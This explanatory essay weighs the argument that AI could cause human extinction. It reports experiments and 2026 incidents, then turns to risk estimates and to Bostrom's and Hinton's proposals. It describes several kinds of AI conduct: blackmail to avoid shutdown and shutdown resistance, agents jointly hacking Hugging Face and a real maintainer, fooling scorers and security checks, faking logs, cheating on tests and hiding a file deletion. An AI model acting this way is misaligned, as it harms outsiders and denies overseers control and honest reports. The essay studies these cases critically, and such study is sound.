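The closest match today is a research agent inside a leading AI company. It can work for long periods, has access to many computers, and may help train its successor. Such an agent could gain a great deal of freedom in the digital world before any outside institution had a chance to refuse. To control factories, laboratories and power stations, it would still need people to hand them over or fail to defend them, and the slow institutions Narayanan and Kapoor describe could make the most difference there.

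## What current AI agents do when something blocks their task

AI agents can now read a company's email, write programs and work for days on their own, so researchers can block an agent's task and watch what it does. If step 3 of the extinction argument is right, some agents should get around the block in ways their users would never have approved, even though nobody gave them a harmful goal.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

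In 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. Claude could infer from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown, as Thorstad recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*.

Anthropic also tested models from other developers. It reported that models from every major provider it tested showed some willingness to do harm when they had enough autonomy and met an obstacle to their goals. The harm included blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have led to someone's death. Anthropic attributed this to deliberate reasoning, not confusion, but said it knew of no such case in real use. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's account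 of the results.

The most innocent explanation for the blackmail is that the model was continuing a familiar plot. The experimenters gave it an inbox with one guilty secret and one deadline, much like the start of a thriller, and it may have learned from thrillers what usually comes next. That could explain where the idea of blackmail came from, but it wouldn't make the threat harmless if the inbox were real. The artificial set-up matters more for estimating how often this would happen, because few real inboxes offer an agent such a clear choice between blackmail and shutdown.

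### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models resist shutdown without placing them in a fictional scenario. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the model learned that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

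The models may have done this because they had been told to solve the problems and nobody had told them that the shutdown mattered more. An office worker might similarly postpone a software update until she has finished a report.

Clearer instructions removed much of the resistance to shutdown. When the models were told to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. It was still 67 per cent when Grok 4 was told to comply even if this interrupted its work, but fell to 2 per cent when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

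Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated shutdown resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, which only required asking for the next problem. Resistance also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. That explanation should have increased resistance if the models were trying to preserve themselves, but not if they were only trying to get the problems solved, since the replacement could solve them.

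Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too. He denies that this is good evidence that models would resist when carrying on would cause a catastrophe, which is what the extinction argument requires. He points out that the maths test was one study of one task with nothing serious at stake, that most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and that DeepMind's clarifications eliminated it.

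Thorstad's point about Grok 4 holds only for the results after the researchers added instructions, since all three of the most capable models resisted before that. The success of clearer instructions is also less reassuring in an emergency, when someone may order a system to stop without explaining how or why. But Thorstad is right that a model continuing to do sums is no evidence of whether it would let people die. Agents attacked real targets in July 2026, the month after his paper appeared.

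### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of hidden text, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with its usual cyber safeguards off to measure their full ability, and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. The people who made the test estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs were impossible to break into through the specified weakness.

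Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They report that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions (Washington Examiner, *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*, 2026).

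The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, so they mostly searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool an automated scorer. They believed this scorer would read their records and reject a flag they had obtained improperly. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 66 wanted passwords or computer access that might be useful more generally. OpenAI had no such scorer, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting their flags on the first day.

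This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they sought information, access and allies because these might help. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and the attack was not motivated by hostility towards it.

The agents protected their shared project, but their treatment of their own survival fits the prediction less obviously. Some ran experiments that were likely to crash them or make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others. One went ahead after another agent told it to do so only if it accepted "permadeath". Many of these volunteers thought they could no longer complete their own task, so they had little to lose. Bostrom had allowed for this, since a program with many copies has little reason to protect any particular one.

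The agents' written reasoning shows that they often recognised the attack as out of bounds. One noted that its user had authorised access only to the target server. Another acknowledged this too but carried on, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it". More than 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board during the attack took part. The investigators searched about 1,300 records and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did.

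A few agents held back. One refused to join what it called malicious activity. Another kept using stolen access but decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying this would manipulate a real person. The agent that had proposed the plan complied.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents made many attempts to deceive a scorer they imagined and to get past automated security checks, but showed only rare and weak signs of hiding from people. About 7 per cent of the agents had falsified small parts of their own records, apparently to test the technique. Hinton's description of agents that conspired to hide their actions from researchers goes further than this evidence. The investigators could not read millions of words themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken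 part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI calls the attack an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve their tasks. Several facts support this. The agents were told to hack something, many had an impossible task, and the model behind most of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some settings, so they may have taken messages from other agents as instructions.

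But the ExploitGym instructions made clear that only the specified weakness counted. An agent can also behave like this when its task doesn't involve hacking. In May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete without realising that it couldn't open the files it needed. The agent tried to break into an internal service to reach them. OpenAI also says that the research model was trained while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. If using them helped agents score better, training may have strengthened the habit.

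### A real target in a simulated test

Something similar happened later that month at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI asked agents, running with internet access and without cyber safeguards, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

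The maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The attack failed, and AISI knows of no harm from it. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's finding of 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two challenges. Those attempts included runs by other models.

AISI accepts some of the blame. According to Cyber Daily, it had set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and it thought this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. It also hadn't told the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The most charitable explanation is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. In August, AISI said it didn't yet know when, or to what extent, the agent had understood that its actions were real.

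Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the test for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

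These results make it less likely that the attack was an honest mistake. Mythos 5 could apparently tell that the attack would do harm, but this often didn't change what it did during the task. However, the targets in these later tests really were simulated, so a model that concluded this was right, even if its reasons were poor. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of misalignment. This seems sound, because a model that finds bad reasons to call a real person simulated is dangerous even if it is sometimes right.

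Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents for which the innocent explanation is much stronger. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after being wrongly told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. That is reassuring, although in most of those records the model probably had no chance to attack anyone.

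### How much instructions and training help

Instructions can reduce such misbehaviour by AI agents, but they don't reliably stop it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. Without any warning, models cheated in 33 per cent of attempts, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with a warning than without one.

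Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes AISI tests in which all five models cheated on hacking tasks and most would not admit it.

Training may do more. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, based on agents working on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

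| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and the rates of two models from the same developer differ by a factor of almost eight. Capable agents therefore don't have to cheat on this scale. Some of the most capable models cheat least, which is evidence against the idea that harmful methods become more common as ability grows. OpenAI also improved quickly. Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but the model it released in November had the best score.

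The table can't show how much of the difference comes from training, because the models also differ in size, age and ability. Some may also behave better because they recognise a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5's successors attacked less, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they recognised the test. If they recognised the test, the improvement might not carry over to real work.

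Anthropic research from August found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Even at the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent of tasks, an agent has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks, assuming each task is independent. Most of those cheats would probably do little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, and rates 79 per cent of them as negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about agents that did what they were asked.

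### Which steps the evidence supports

The July incidents are the best evidence so far for step 3. Agents sought access, passwords and allies to finish their assigned tasks, and harmed or tried to harm outsiders in the process. The evidence that agents seek resources and control is stronger than the evidence that they seek survival, since DeepMind's models accepted replacement and some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own runs.

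The incidents also give some support to the version of step 2 in which training produces a goal nobody assigned. OpenAI wanted to know whether its agents could exploit particular weaknesses, but many of the agents pursued a passing score after concluding that the real task was impossible. The agents that refused to join in or limited the damage did have some other concerns, though these rarely prevailed.

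The evidence on step 4 is mixed. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about an earlier break-in on 27 June, but staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI then noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. But the agents depended entirely on other people's computers. The attack lost most of its force when many of the agents suddenly stopped running, and Hugging Face shut out the rest by cancelling their access.

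None of this bears on step 5, and it is weak evidence about step 1, because a system can break into a company without being far better than people at nearly everything. It also does not close the gap that Thorstad identified. The July attacks had real victims and were not a single study of a single task, but they did not involve resistance to shutdown, and nobody's life was at stake. OpenAI's investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something much worse to get the same passing score. One agent refused to delete Hugging Face's machines, which suggests that at least some of the agents had a limit, but the refusal does not show where that limit would have been if deleting the machines had been the only way to pass.

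## How likely extinction is thought to be, and what Bostrom and Hinton now recommend

Nobody can work out the chance of extinction from past cases, because there are none. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that no scientific method can determine the odds. Many people still give a number, and the easiest numbers to examine come from people who split the argument into steps, guess a probability for each and multiply.

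### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (April 2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, assigned probabilities to the claims in a closely related argument. That argument ends in humanity's permanent disempowerment by 2070, rather than its extinction. Each probability below assumes that the claims above it are true.

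| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would let it do | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
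| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave only 40 per cent to the claim about difficulty, partly because he thought training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot and expected ordinary tests to reveal many faults. He was also unsure that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to full disempowerment. He put that at about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which leaves people a lot of room to react. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

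Companies now sell agents that plan and act on their own, so someone might set the first two figures close to 100 per cent. The other four would then give a result of about 10 per cent. Thorstad would lower the result, arguing that the premises about difficulty and power-seeking both depend on showing that many agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and that nobody has shown this. Halving the figures for those two premises would reduce Carlsmith's original result to 1.3 per cent.

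### What multiplication does to a guess

Splitting an argument into many steps can make its conclusion look too unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. Suppose a cautious person never gives any step a probability above 90 per cent. With six steps, the product can't exceed about 53 per cent. With twenty, it can't exceed about 12 per cent, even if the argument is the same one cut into smaller pieces.

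When people estimate the chance of each step in an argument, they may also forget to assume that the earlier steps are true. Suppose AI is either easy or hard to control, and each is equally likely. If it is hard, each of two bad events has a 90 per cent chance. If it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. Taken separately, each event has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying gives 25 per cent. But the chance that both happen is 41 per cent, because the first event is a strong sign that control is hard.

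Carlsmith discusses both problems, and adds that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. For example, someone might release a dangerous system by accident. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admits that this proves little, since he was already used to the old figures. He also points out that merging premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.

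The uncertainty of the inputs seems a bigger problem than the number of steps. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five figures by ten percentage points would have given 12 per cent, and lowering each by ten would have given about 2 per cent. It is hard to think of any evidence available in 2021 that could have shown whether a chance was 40 or 50 per cent. His own low and high inputs gave estimates from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

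### Who expects what, and by when

Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humans at 10 to 20 per cent. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, describes this as the chance after superintelligence is developed, and gives no date. Scott Alexander puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, and Pinker notes that Alexander gives no date either.

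In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that month, talks mainly about losing control. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November he told a Toronto audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. A takeover need not kill anyone, and Christiano was less definite about deaths, writing in September that "most people could die" if people permanently lost control of a superintelligence.

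AI researchers as a group tend to give lower figures. The usual benchmark is still a survey of 2,778 researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. A minority with high estimates can raise the mean this far above the median. If eight people in ten say 5 per cent and two say 60, the median is 5 and the mean is 16.

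| Who | Date of estimate | What would happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | May 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | Over 10% |
| AI researchers (median) | Autumn 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Hinton | August 2025, repeated March 2026 | Extinction | No date, after superintelligence | 10–20% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
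| Alexander | Reported November 2026 | Extinction | No date | 20–33% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | Within three years | "High" |

Carlsmith and Hubinger both say "over 10 per cent", but their estimates differ greatly because they cover different periods. Spread evenly, Hubinger's 10 per cent over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, while Carlsmith's 10 per cent between 2022 and 2070 is about 0.2 per cent a year. Hubinger's figure is also for extinction alone. Lists of famous estimates usually omit such details. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 per cent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with a warning that people mean different things by "doom".

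AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey, and roughly 86 per cent did not take part. One of them was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined because he thought they promoted the idea that AI is an existential threat. If many others declined for that reason, the published figures are too high. If researchers didn't respond because they were too worried or too busy, that would also have distorted the result, in ways nobody can measure. Dominitz and Manski describe this missing-data problem.

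Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In summer 2024, a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" (wording from UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Only 3 per cent put existential risk first. The two surveys are compatible, since someone can think extinction has a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about fake news, which already exists. Opinion may have moved since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

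People who seek out the subject give far higher numbers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer beforehand was between 40 and 60 per cent, though the organisers had changed the question slightly. Carlsmith says his friends and colleagues are heavily selected for concern about AI, and he finds it hard to correct for this.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the survey's question to 241 models. The models learned from human writing, so their answer is probably not independent of the human estimates and adds little to them.

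### Moods and decisions

Pinker objects that numbers like these express moods. Carlsmith comes close to agreeing. He wrote that his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 per cent "depending on my mood". Pinker also jokes that Alexander must think extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination, and links to a betting market. The comparison helps his case, because traders who misjudge Rubio lose money and so have a reason to be careful, while nobody could collect on a correct bet that everyone would die.

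Defenders of such estimates reply that people have to act on some estimate, whether or not they state it. A government that lets companies build superintelligence is treating the risk as low enough to accept. Carlsmith also prefers a rough number to a phrase such as "significant risk", because readers can see what he means and disagree with it.

This is a good reply, but it only justifies an estimate precise enough for the decision being made. Axios points out that almost nobody would accept a 10 per cent risk from a plane or a nuclear reactor. Almost nobody would accept 2 per cent either, so the difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to board. The estimate matters more when refusing is also dangerous, as Bostrom now argues it is with superintelligence.

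### Bostrom's risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence with the right goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest calculation asks when launching superintelligence immediately would raise the average life expectancy of people now alive. Without it, he gives them 40 more years on average. With it, he supposes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching is better when

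(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. If it also made life twice as good, the limit would be 67 per cent.

People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is

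*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. The rate at which safety work shrinks the risk is *r*. If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk today | Shrinks by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
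|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk by more than the share of people who die because of the delay. If the risk is 20 per cent and shrinks by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by two percentage points. But in the model, 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and four fifths of them, or 2 per cent of people, would otherwise have survived the launch. The best delay is therefore short. When safety work achieves almost nothing, launching at once is best in the model, even at a risk of 50 per cent.

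The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, because that rate gives an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent of the population. With that rate in the formula, the best delay rises from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best delay would still be years instead of months.

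In Bostrom's more complicated models, caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the delay, and a much better life after the launch shortens it. He also expects safety work to go fastest just after researchers have the finished system, when they can examine it directly and use it to help. In many cases he therefore favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment.

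He is wary of other kinds of pause. One that comes too early might achieve nothing and make people less willing to pause later. A ban might move the work into secret military projects, or become permanent by accident. He thinks the leading company could use up its lead over its rivals on a pause, with fewer of these dangers, though he says these leads now last only a few months. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

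This advice fits Bostrom's view that a superintelligence is dangerous if it has the wrong goal when it becomes able to act freely. On that view, the best time for extra care is just before people give it that freedom. The advice also matches his 2003 recommendation to build superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care.

But parts of the same account weaken the case for the plan. In his model of safety testing, a system with an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 80 per cent of the time. But a system planning a treacherous turn might be most likely to pass when it was most dangerous. The plan also assumes that a system is fairly safe until people deploy it, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

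### Häggström's criticism

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the case for rushing ahead "abhorrent". His main objection is that the calculation counts only people alive today, even though Bostrom made his name partly by arguing for the importance of future generations. This restriction largely determines the result. If the future could hold a thousand times as many people as are alive now, each percentage point of extinction risk would mean 80 billion fewer expected lives, ten times the present population. Even a delay of many decades would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one point.

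Bostrom states the restriction openly and leaves the wider question for later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusion whenever someone attacks it. Bostrom has since told online critics that he doesn't endorse this perspective all things considered, and regards it as one part of a more complex view. Philosophers commonly work out what a view implies without holding it, but a policymaker is more likely to remember the surgery analogy than the restriction.

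Häggström also objects that the model counts years of well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. Nobody could opt out of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery. He wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds one, and points out that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

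Another critic raised a further problem with the averages. Bostrom notes that the risk could also mean the expected share of people who die at launch. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, which is more than 40, so the launch would be acceptable under the simple model. Hardly anyone would agree, which suggests that life expectancy alone is a poor guide to whether a risk is acceptable.

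### Hinton's mothers and babies

Bostrom's timing formula would give a recommended delay of at most eight months if the risk started at Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent and shrank by a tenth each year. Hinton doesn't think people will be able to stop a superintelligence from taking control, so he focuses on changing what it cares about. Rogelberg reports his proposal that developers give AI a "maternal instinct" so that it treats weaker humans with sympathy. A baby and its mother are the only case he can think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

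The proposal follows from his view of control as a subgoal. If he is right, locks and off switches will protect people only for a while, but a system that cared about people would have a reason not to harm them even when nobody could stop it. This would directly address step 2 of the extinction argument.

Hinton's comparison does not explain how to create a maternal instinct in an AI. Evolution gave mothers this instinct over millions of years, but developers have only training, which could reward a system as much for appearing to care as for caring. Mothers also care most about their own children, sometimes at the expense of other people's. A company might train an AI to be devoted to its customers, or a government might train one to be devoted to its citizens, leaving everyone else unprotected.

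Even if a superintelligence cared for people as a mother cares for her baby, people would lose some control over their lives. A baby can get its mother to feed it, but it doesn't decide where the family lives, and a good mother will take scissors away from it however much it screams. Babies also grow up and run their own lives, whereas people might stay dependent for good. That would be disempowerment, though a much better outcome than extinction.

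### Testing before release

Hinton also wants government action, and told reporters in September 2026 that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. Ma reports that Hinton welcomed AI companies' support for slowing down but thought it wasn't enough. He wants the government to have independent evaluators test models, and compares this to how the US Food and Drug Administration checks that medicines are safe. He says regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, because its purpose isn't to stop people from developing AI or getting rich from it.

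This advice reflects his view of AI companies as well as of AI itself. He told Rogelberg that short-term profit drives the companies' research, and that researchers mostly follow their curiosity instead of asking what will happen to humanity. If so, someone without a stake in the product should decide whether it is safe.

The comparison with medicines is weaker than it looks because an AI model, unlike a medicine, could detect that it is being tested and behave better until the test is over. Models can also do harm before release, so inspectors would have to start during training and have access to records that companies prefer to keep private.

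Bostrom accepts that a rule allowing deployment only after a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but he thinks sensible standards could be hard to write precisely enough. Medical regulators can count how many patients recovered, but nobody yet has a comparable measure of whether a system would leave people alive once it no longer needed them.
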